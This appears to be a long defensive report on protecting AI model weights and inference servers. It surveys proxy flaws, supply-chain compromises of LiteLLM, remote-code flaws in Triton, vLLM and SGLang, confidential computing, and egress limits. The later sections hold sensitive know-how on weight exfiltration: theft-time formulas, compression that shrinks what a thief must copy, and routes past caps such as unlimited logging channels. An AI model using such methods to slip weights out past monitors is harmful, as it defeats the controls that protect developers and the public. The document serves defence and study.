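In Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, the security company Doyensec lists flaws it has often met when testing safe proxies. It tested proxies for administrators, but most of the flaws have a counterpart at a model's interface:

| Typical flaw | How it could appear at a model's proxy | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web bugs in the control panel | A malicious page makes an administrator's browser raise a quota | Keep the panel read-only |
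| Forged approval messages | An attacker replays an old chat message that approved a policy change | Tie each signed approval to one exact change |
| False status reports | A hijacked server reports short answers, so the quota never runs out | Let the proxy count the output itself |
| Careless default templates | A new application starts with access to every model and field | Start with no permissions |
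| Staff can edit their own permissions | A hijacked account joins the group that approves changes | Let a different team control membership |
| Interfaces with different rules | The proxy blocks log-probabilities in single requests but not in batches | Use the same policy check everywhere |
| Local rules override global ones | One application's policy turns log-probabilities back on | Allow local rules only to be stricter |
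| Uneven log retention | The proxy deletes answers after a week, but a backup keeps them for a year | Set one deletion date for all copies |

Doyensec also observes that operations teams usually drive these projects and put availability ahead of confidentiality. A model's proxy could also favor availability over confidentiality if the product team builds it alone, because that team hears about every refused customer and seldom about a leak. According to Doyensec, anyone who breaks into a company's network should look at these proxies first.

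### Searches for open proxies

Attackers look for AI proxies on a large scale. GreyNoise counted 91,403 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 percent, in eleven days from 28 December, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The two machines tried more than 73 model names from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, looking for badly configured proxies that would give access to commercial models. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, which a filter for dangerous prompts would not have caught.

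Resale is a likely motive. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that, around the same time, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions from a campaign that found open AI systems, tested them and sold access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. The web page *Active Campaign Detected* links one of GreyNoise's two addresses to this marketplace. Common targets were Ollama servers and model APIs that anyone on the internet could use without logging in.

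These buyers want to use models at someone else's expense and don't need the weights. Neither GreyNoise nor Pillar reports an attempt to copy any. Requiring authentication for every operation, including listing the available models, would have stopped both the searches and the free use. An open inference server still endangers a closed model, because strangers can send malformed requests directly to the software that holds the weights.

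### Two million planted secrets

Requests often pass through several companies before they reach a model. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers one API and forwards their requests to many hosting companies. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports what happened to about two million prompts with secrets planted in them.

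Moore's team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, such as working AWS keys to empty accounts. No legitimate system had a reason to use them, so any use showed that someone had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

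Dragos found thefts at three hosting companies, none of which had noticed. At one of them, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys contained in those requests. Some of the keys were in requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic at the outer layer, where the company receives requests. This is unconfirmed but fits the evidence well. An outer layer that couldn't read the text would have reduced the harm. Applications can encrypt each prompt so that only the inner proxy can decrypt it. The outer layer can then see who is calling and how much they send, but it can't check the text.

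Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price and read customers' prompts through ordinary request logging. One person in France typed stolen passwords into a Dragos test server by hand. A router could have limited such leaks by forwarding requests only to companies on a fixed list and naming every company on the route. Routers can also steal prompts. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes tests in which 17 free routers touched planted AWS credentials they had received in requests.

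Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and several devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. A retention setting has no effect unless the software implements it. Planted secrets are a practical way for a developer to test its own proxy and suppliers.

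In response, OpenRouter removed three hosting companies and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It found no breach of its own systems and is adapting the method for regular checks. OpenRouter didn't name the three companies it removed, but it links to incident reports from Together AI, Phala and Novita. According to ENTER.CO's summary of those reports, an attacker had compromised a Phala server that processed requests, and a routing error at Novita had sent customers' requests to MiniMax for more than five months.

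Dragos put its secrets in prompts, so its experiment could detect the theft or misuse of prompts but not the theft of weights. The break-in at Phala comes closest to a theft of weights, since an attacker who controls a server running a closed model might go on to copy the model. To reduce that risk, the proxy's machine should hold no weights, and its credentials should not give access to the machine that stores them.

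### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice

A gateway such as LiteLLM may hold a company's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, though it holds no weights. Wiz saw attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. A developer's proxy for its own model needs only one credential, a certificate for reaching the inference server, and special hardware can hold the private key so that nobody can copy it.

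In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The group had hijacked Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, LiteLLM hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it ran the hijacked one, which stole the token for publishing on PyPI. The malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes. Help Net Security reports that an archive of stolen data that researchers analysed in August had links to 2,488 corporate domains. LiteLLM could have prevented the theft by using one verified version of Trivy and keeping the publishing token away from the step that ran it.

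The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). On 27 May, an employee's change put the master key to an experimental system for AI coding agents in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the system, found a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full rights, and used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

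LiteLLM normally releases software only after approval from an account locked to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the poisoned version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for an hour and 41 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

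Cancelling the key in May would have closed this route. A token limited to proposing code changes would also have kept the attacker out of the release system. The device rule alone might not have been enough because, as Wang admits, the owner's token could have switched it off. Releases of a model's proxy should require approval through a device that no online account can override. Someone who inserts malicious code into the proxy can read every prompt and remove every check on replies, even though the weights are on another machine.

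The attacker mainly searched the systems it entered for tokens that give access to AI models. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, someone was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which models the credentials could access. Companies that run such a gateway can limit the damage from the next poisoned version by installing only releases they have checked and by letting the gateway connect only to the model providers it needs. Malware on the gateway machine could still read the keys, but sending them to the attacker would be much harder.

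## Securing the inference server behind the proxy

The contract tool's proxy forwards only a block of text and two settings, but a bug in the code that processes them could still let an attacker into the inference server.

Inference software often includes C or C++ code, where the programmer has to make sure that data fits the space reserved for it. Suppose a decoder reserves 1,000 bytes for part of an image and then copies in 5,000. The extra 4,000 bytes overwrite whatever follows in memory. If that includes the address of the code to run next, whoever made the image can change the address and take control of the program. In simpler flaws, the software runs part of a message or file as code.

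The best-documented flaws are in open-source inference software, including NVIDIA's Triton and the community projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers of closed models don't publish all the software they run, so outsiders can't tell which of these flaws affected them. According to Oligo Security, SGLang's listed users include xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

### How an error message exposed Triton

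In May 2025 the security company Wiz told NVIDIA about a chain of flaws that could let someone without a login take over a Triton server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* traces the chain to the component that runs models written in Python. This component uses one process to handle requests and another to load and run the model. The processes exchange data through a shared memory region whose long random name outsiders were not supposed to know.

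1. An unusually large request caused an error, and the error message that Triton returned to the caller contained the full name of the memory area.
2. Triton also lets callers use shared memory for their own inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. The caller gives the name of an area, and Triton reads and writes there. Triton didn't check who owned the area, so it accepted the name of its own private one.
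3. The caller could then read and change the messages between the two processes through ordinary API calls, and use this to take control of the server. Wiz did not publish the details of this last step.

Wiz lists model theft first among the consequences. NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07 on 4 August, 81 days after the report.

The contract tool's proxy would have broken this chain at step 2, because its policy has no operation for registering shared memory. It might not have stopped the leak in step 1. A proxy should therefore replace the server's error messages with fixed text such as "request failed" and keep the originals for staff.

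Researchers found other flaws in Triton that summer. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two that could each crash the server, both in the code that reads web requests sent in pieces. A proxy that writes its own requests would not forward the attacker's pieces. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) covers a flaw from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, in Triton's internal messages. Combined with other flaws, it gave an attacker the server's most powerful account. NVIDIA's September *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists another way to corrupt the shared memory area affected by that flaw. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) announces further Triton updates in August 2026, so a developer that runs Triton should expect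 more flaws to be found.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread by copying

A large model runs on many processors, so its server usually consists of several processes that send each other messages. The sender converts its data into bytes, and the receiver converts them back, a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that the receiver runs during deserialisation. Anyone who can send a pickle message to a process that deserialises it can therefore run code in that process.

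In 2024 Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle messages over a network connection without checking who had sent them. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, and SGLang's developers noted this in a comment at the top of their vulnerable file. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved.

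An attacker needed only a network connection to the internal channel, without a password. Such channels should be private, but Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. An attacker could use one vulnerable machine to copy model data or reach other systems.

| Software | Response to Oligo's report |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
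| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a secret-key check on each message in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with the msgpack format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Only incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix when Oligo published |

JSON and msgpack carry data without executable instructions, so switching to them removes the cause of the vulnerability. NVIDIA's check blocks messages from senders without the secret key, but an attacker who takes over a process that holds the key could still send harmful messages to the other processes.

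The proxy would not have blocked a ShadowMQ attack, because messages between the server's processes never pass through it. Network controls have to ensure that only those processes can reach the channels they use.

### A malicious video in vLLM

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the severity of a vLLM flaw disclosed that February at 9.8 out of 10. Like the Triton chain, the attack began with an error message. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't easily predict their location. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message included a memory address, which removed much of this protection.

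The attacker then sent a link to a specially made video. vLLM decoded videos with the OpenCV library, which contained its own copy of FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 image decoder stored brightness in a large area of memory and colour in smaller ones. A file could swap these areas, and the decoder didn't check their sizes, so the brightness data overflowed the smaller area. The attacker could use the overflow to run commands on the server.

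By default, vLLM doesn't require a password. Even if the operator had set one, part of the API processed the video before checking the password. The flaw affected only servers running a video model. Version 0.14.1 fixed it by removing memory addresses from the error messages and updating OpenCV.

The contract tool's proxy accepts only text, so it would have blocked both the image and the video. A product that needs video can't rely on its proxy in the same way. The proxy might have to decode the malicious file to recognise it, which could expose the proxy to the same bug.

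### Code that arrives with a model

A model download usually includes a chat template as well as the weights. The template is a short script that arranges the user's text and the developer's instructions in the form the model expects. SGLang ran these templates without restrictions in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, an attacker could put Python code in a model's template, and the code would run on the next reranking request after someone loaded the model.

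CERT/CC recommended running templates in a restricted mode. It got no reply from SGLang's maintainers before it disclosed the flaw in April 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) notes that llama_cpp_python and vLLM had similar flaws earlier.

Some models also come with Python files. vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that should keep it from running them unless the operator agrees, but Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* describes versions that ran some of this code without checking the setting. The code ran as the server started, before it had received any request. Version 0.14.0 fixed this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* covers another flaw, in which vLLM turned the setting on for two families of models, whatever the operator had chosen. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a safety check that did not run when the operator used Python's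 optimised mode, which skips checks of this type. vLLM fixed it in version 0.22.0.

A proxy can't stop code that arrives in a model file. It could have refused reranking requests, but an attacker could exploit the three vLLM flaws without any request from a customer. A developer serving its own model is at less risk than someone who downloads models from strangers, but its staff may load open models for comparison, and an insider could alter a template. The inference server should load only signed model files, with signatures that cover the template and settings as well as the weights.

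### Hardening the server, in order

A developer should begin by removing features that its product doesn't use. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a debugging tool in SGLang that, once switched on, accepted instructions from anyone who could reach it and could run them as code in the process that schedules the model's work. The contract tool's server doesn't need this debugging tool, video support or reranking. Removing such code from the installed software is better than switching it off, because someone can switch it back on by mistake. This also applies to libraries bundled with other libraries, such as the copy of FFmpeg in OpenCV.

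If the product needs images or video, a separate program should decode them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Google counts video encoding as processing untrusted data and requires a sandbox for it even when colleagues have reviewed the code. For a model, the sandbox could turn each image into plain pixels. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, takes exactly 3,000,000 bytes, so the process with the weights only has to check the length and read the numbers. An attacker who takes over the decoder can send false pixels but can't steal the weights, because the sandbox doesn't contain them. Using a fresh sandbox for each file also keeps the attacker from reading the next customer's images. Google reports that sandboxing can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, but here only the decoding would slow down.

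The firewall that keeps the process holding the weights off the internet should also protect the server's internal channels, and each process should have to prove its identity to the others.

Every program on the server should come from reviewed code. Google enforces this with Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that software and its settings come from code that a colleague has approved. Google accepts that this check can slow early development and runs some experiments without it. Experiments that skip the check should not share a machine with the weights.

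Google separates its own workloads by security needs into four groups, which it calls workload security rings. It does this because an attacker who takes over one program can sometimes use a flaw in the operating system or processor to reach others on the same machine. The third column gives examples of how a model developer might use the same groups.

| Ring | What Google puts in it | What a model developer could put in it | Where it runs |
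|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to the whole company's security | The process with the weights, and the server that holds their key | Dedicated machines |
| Sensitive | Services that hold user data or could cause large outages | The proxy and its logs | Production machines |
| Hardened | Less critical programs that are reviewed or sandboxed | Image and video decoders | Production or development machines |
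| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Experiments and downloaded models | Development machines |

Google can run its foundational services on dedicated machines because the services are fairly small. A popular model needs far more hardware, and a developer may want to lend idle graphics processors to researchers at night. Under Google's rules, a machine changes groups only after staff or software have removed all its work, restarted it and thoroughly checked its firmware, the software built into the hardware. Lending machines for a few hours would therefore be slow and expensive.

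Patching comes last in this order because it works only on known flaws, but it is still urgent. In 2025, Trail of Bits used automated tools to flag possible bugs in Triton but still needed an engineer to work out whether an attacker could use them. In 2026, AI models can do much of both jobs. They can also identify a flaw by comparing the fixed version of a program with the old one, which is easy with open-source software because the fix is public. A developer should assume that attacks could begin within hours of a fix's release and prepare to install critical fixes that quickly. If testing takes longer, the proxy can refuse requests that use the affected feature in the meantime, as OX Security suggested for video in vLLM.

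An update can also bring new flaws. SGLang's debugging flaw affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, so anyone who moved from 0.5.9 to 0.5.11 to fix the template flaw installed a version with the debugging flaw. Removing the debugging tool would have protected them from it. RAND's design for SL5 data centres likewise includes only minimal, purpose-built features.

### How approved code gets the weight key

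Confidential computing allows only specific code on specific hardware to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describe designs that work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key on a separate key server. It reviews the inference software and records a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
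2. When the inference server starts, a security chip measures each program before it runs. It combines each new fingerprint with the previous result, m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(program)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. A change to any program changes the final result.
3. The processor runs the inference software in a protected area of memory, which it encrypts and closes to the operating system and the cloud company's staff. It also disables debugging tools.
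4. The key server sends a random number that it will accept only once. The hardware signs a report containing this number, the final measurement and a public encryption key made inside the protected area. The private key it signs with should never leave the hardware. This step is called attestation.
5. The key server checks the signature, makes sure the manufacturer hasn't revoked the hardware's certificate, and compares the measurement with its list of approved software.
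6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight key with the public key from the report. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it and load the weights.

Someone who copies the encrypted file from storage gets nothing useful. Neither does someone who starts a modified server, because its measurement isn't on the list. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

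The weights also have to reach the graphics processors. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, can create a protected area of their own. If a processor can't, the developer has to connect it to the protected area on the main computer.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 once it is available. RAND requires that the hardware resist physical attack, that the weight key be generated and stored inside the protected area, and that auditors approve and sign the code in advance.

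### Confidential computing for frontier models

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes keeping most inference software away from the weights. A small trusted program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerators and runs calculations for the rest of the server. The other software handles requests and can change often, but it cannot access the decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an internal build system has signed.

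Under this design, an attacker who exploits a bug in the request-handling software still has to break into the loader. Anthropic described the design as early research and said it was building its own version. It also said it would have to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators wasn't mature.

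In 2026, companies have promoted confidential computing mainly for two other purposes. One is to let customers run a closed model on their own machines without being able to copy it. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which the weights arrive encrypted and a key server releases the key after attestation. In September the company OPAQUE released an open standard with the same aim, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration uses artificial evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. The tests check whether the software follows the standard's rules, so a developer would still have to test its own hardware.

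The other purpose is to protect customers' data from the model's developer. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere began offering this in September. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the model runs in a protected virtual machine and that an Intel service checks the attestation. Cohere also plans to publish the software so auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' text. These products show that the technology works for real customers, but none of the sources shows that a leading developer protects all its frontier weights this way.

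### What attestation can't detect

Attestation shows which code started, but that code can still have bugs. A server running the vLLM version with the video flaw would produce the correct measurement and receive the weight key. An attacker could then use the flaw to run commands on that approved server. After a fix, the developer should remove the old version from the approved list and restart every server still running it, since those servers already have the key.

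Physical attacks are also possible. Help Net Security notes that a key server can't tell a genuine signature from one made with a key extracted from the hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that NVIDIA's protected mode controls who can read a graphics processor's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, so someone who gets past this control with a hardware probe could read the weights directly. Cohere's *Security Model* lists further gaps, including measurements of timing or power use that reveal secrets, and a cloud company's ability to stop the service.

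Confidential computing also protects only hardware that supports it. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected system is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin machines, and traffic between racks doesn't get this encryption. One older machine in a cluster breaks the protection. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing an added delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent, or two to four seconds for a summary that normally takes 20. They believe this is why most inference still runs without confidential computing.

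### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, makes raw copies of a graphics processor's memory harder to use. Inference software normally stores a model's layers in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief can work out where each part belongs. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the two-megabyte blocks that hold them. It also fills the connection to the graphics processor with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

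The researchers copied the memory of a graphics processor and tried to rebuild the model from it. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM caused no measurable delay in normal operation. Scattering the blocks took about 1.5 seconds per graphics processor, and the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. Scattering the blocks again while the model is running gives more protection but slows the service if done too often.

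The blocks still contain unencrypted weights, so a thief with a better way of matching them might rebuild more. The researchers also simulated the attack that taps the connection and tested it on a small image classifier. CloakLM assumes that the inference server is secure, so it would not stop an attacker who got in through Triton or vLLM. That attacker could read the map of where each block belongs.

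## Limiting how much data can leave

An attacker who gets past the proxy and takes over the inference server, perhaps through an unpatched bug, still has to get the decrypted weights out of that machine's memory and off the server. If only 10 GB of data can leave, the attacker can steal at most 10 GB, however they got in.

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time. Greenblatt (2024) proposed one for inference servers in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small enough to leave under any practical cap, but model weights are so large that a developer might be able to serve its customers normally and still keep a thief from getting a full copy, even if the thief controls every server.

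### How long a theft takes

A developer can estimate the protection with one division:

time to theft = effective size of the weights / usable outgoing rate

The effective size is the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. RAND advises developers to assume it is at least ten times smaller than the weights' size in memory. A thief can keep only four bits of each weight and still have a good model. Many models also consist of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

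The usable rate is the part of the outgoing traffic that the attacker can fill with stolen data. A service that sends 1,000 GB a day could leak a 1,000 GB model in one day if the attacker could use all of that traffic, or in ten days if the attacker could use a tenth of it. If the model's effective size is only 100 GB, a tenth of the traffic would be enough to leak it in one day.

Whether ten days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer responds and how soon the model loses its value. Rinberg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on verifying inference, distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene, so only an automatic limit can stop it. For instance, 10,000 hijacked servers might each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to find it. A slow theft takes months or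 years, by which time the model may no longer be valuable. This delay limits commercial losses but, as Nevo argues, not the danger of misuse.

Making a theft take longer also helps little if nobody is monitoring for it. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing a theft each day, a 200-day theft has about a 13 percent chance of going unnoticed (0.99^200). If the daily chance of noticing is 0.1 percent, that rises to about 82 percent.

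### RAND's caps for a 1 TB model

RAND suggests caps for its three highest security levels. This table applies them to a 1 TB model, and the last column uses RAND's tenfold discount.

| RAND's example | Data allowed per year | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: an outgoing link limited to 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB (0.35%) | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB (60%) | 20 months | 2 months |
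| SL4: all connections together limited to 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB (5%) | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network | 600 GB (60%) | 20 months | 2 months |

The two SL3 examples are inconsistent, although both apply to the interface that lets researchers run any code next to the weights. A link limited to 400 KB an hour carries about 290 MB a month, too little for one researcher's monthly quota of 1 GB. A researcher who used the full quota would take 12 GB a year, more than the 1 percent (10 GB) that RAND suggests as a total. If 50 researchers shared 10 GB a year equally, each could export about 17 MB a month, enough for about 800 of the 20 KB probes that interpretability researchers might want.

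The slow link is still fast enough for results that people read directly. At 400 KB an hour, it carries about 890 bits per second, while RAND estimates that a researcher reads no more than about 100 bits per second.

The SL5 figure looks looser than the SL4 one because it covers a different kind of transfer. At SL4, data flows out continuously without anyone approving each message. At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the storage devices they use can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

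RAND says further research is needed to set the SL4 threshold more accurately. Its experts argued heatedly about the value of output limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. The experts may have had different uses in mind, because a cap that gives a research team plenty of room can make a public product unworkable.

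### Why a public product doesn't fit under the cap

A cap of 5% of 1 TB a year allows about 137 MB a day, or 12.7 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. That is enough for about 23,000 summaries of 1,000 words each per day. The lawyer's contract tool can receive at most 40 MB a day under its policy, so three such tools could run at full use within the cap.

A popular service needs to send out far more data than the SL4 cap allows. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of traffic a day exceeds the cap by a factor of 7,300. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 forum post, identifies this as the main difficulty with Greenblatt's proposal, because a developer can't set the limit below what its customers need. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, it is reasonably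 likely that a company's total outflow is of comparable scale to the weights of its best model, and the method depends on this. The period matters a great deal, though, because a defender of a 1 TB model would have plenty of time if 1 TB left each year, but not if 1 TB left each day.

RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights, but the developer needs one cap for all the copies together. Adding sites therefore doesn't raise the amount of data it can safely send. If each site had its own 5 percent, 7,300 sites could send customers their 1,000 GB a day, but a thief who controlled all the sites could take just as much.

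A limit set at the level of normal traffic is still useful because it turns a fast theft into an intermediate one. If a thief used the whole connection, customers would stop getting answers and someone would investigate. To stay hidden, the thief might take only 1 percent of the traffic, or 10 GB a day, and would need 100 days for the full 1 TB or ten days for an effective 100 GB. To slow the theft further, the developer has to reduce the share of traffic that can carry hidden data, for example by checking whether each reply came from the model.

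The cap also has to cover every way out of the protected area. Logs, error reports and backups leave the server too, and an attacker could get around a strict limit on answers by sending the weights through a logging connection that has no limit.

### What developers have put in place

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale of safeguards that is separate from RAND's SL3. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits among more than 100 new controls and calls them preliminary and experimental.

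Anthropic gives no figures for its limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It says it expects to reach limits low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult over time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the accompanying announcement, adds that introducing the limits forced the company to understand how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. A developer could get this benefit before its limits are strict enough to stop a thief. The ASL-3 measures don't aim to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has raised the possibility of moving weights to networks with no outside connection, and sees the limits as preparation for that.

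The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by requiring hardware that physically limits how much data can leave a "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network where models run. The draft, which acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, leaves each developer to set the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. According to the draft, this approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

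The draft avoids the public-product problem because its design has no public product or outside network connections. Its main use case is a company whose AI systems do research internally, but the developer still has to save bandwidth. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, combining results inside, or sending out only an experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and mention carrying the updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

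Limits set in software are easier to introduce. *SNAS* (2026) describes those used by Snowflake, a data company whose customers run their own code in sandboxes in its cloud. A small program in each machine's operating system gives every outgoing packet an earliest departure time, based on the packet's size and the permitted rate. Snowflake can adjust the rate for each machine to balance customers' needs against the protection of its infrastructure. But an attacker who took over the operating system could adjust it too, which is why RAND wants the SL4 limit in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data faster than the limit allows.

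### How small a thief can make the weights

A cap is only as good as the estimate of how much a thief needs to take. Companies compress models so that they run cheaply, and the compressed model has to work at once. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far this could go:

1. They split each layer's weights into small groups and used k-means clustering, which sorts similar items together, to find a limited set of typical groups.
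2. They replaced each group with the number of the typical group closest to it, then compressed the remaining error the same way, up to four times.
3. From these numbers they rebuilt approximate weights, as a thief would after the theft.
4. They trained the rebuilt model further to recover the lost quality.

They measured the results on the MMLU knowledge test, on which guessing scores about 25.

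| Model and amount of retraining | Bits kept per weight | Compression compared with 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

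The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what the small model's developer used to train it. The retraining didn't teach the model much by itself, since a model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining.

Brown and colleagues summarise their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, which is more than these tests support. Their 16-fold result is the one at 1.15 bits, which is actually 14-fold. The model's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but it gave the correct next token in ordinary text about a third less probability on average. The larger model lost much more at similar compression, although it had only a twentieth of the retraining. Brown and colleagues based a 160-fold figure for Llama 3 70B on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't run full tests of the resulting model.

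The match between compressed and original weights improved as models got larger. If that also holds for the quality of frontier models, RAND's tenfold discount may be too small. But a developer should count bits per weight rather than apply one discount on top of another. The Kimi K3 download already uses about four bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would only shrink it from 1.56 TB to about 400 GB.

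### From compression to theft time

Brown and colleagues use a more detailed version of the formula for theft time:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. The example is a model like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB at 16 bits each). The attacker controls the server and has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what they receive. These assumptions give the following times:

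| What each account receives per day | Data per account | Theft without compression | Theft with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Also one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance each day of noticing a text-only theft, compression raises the theft's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

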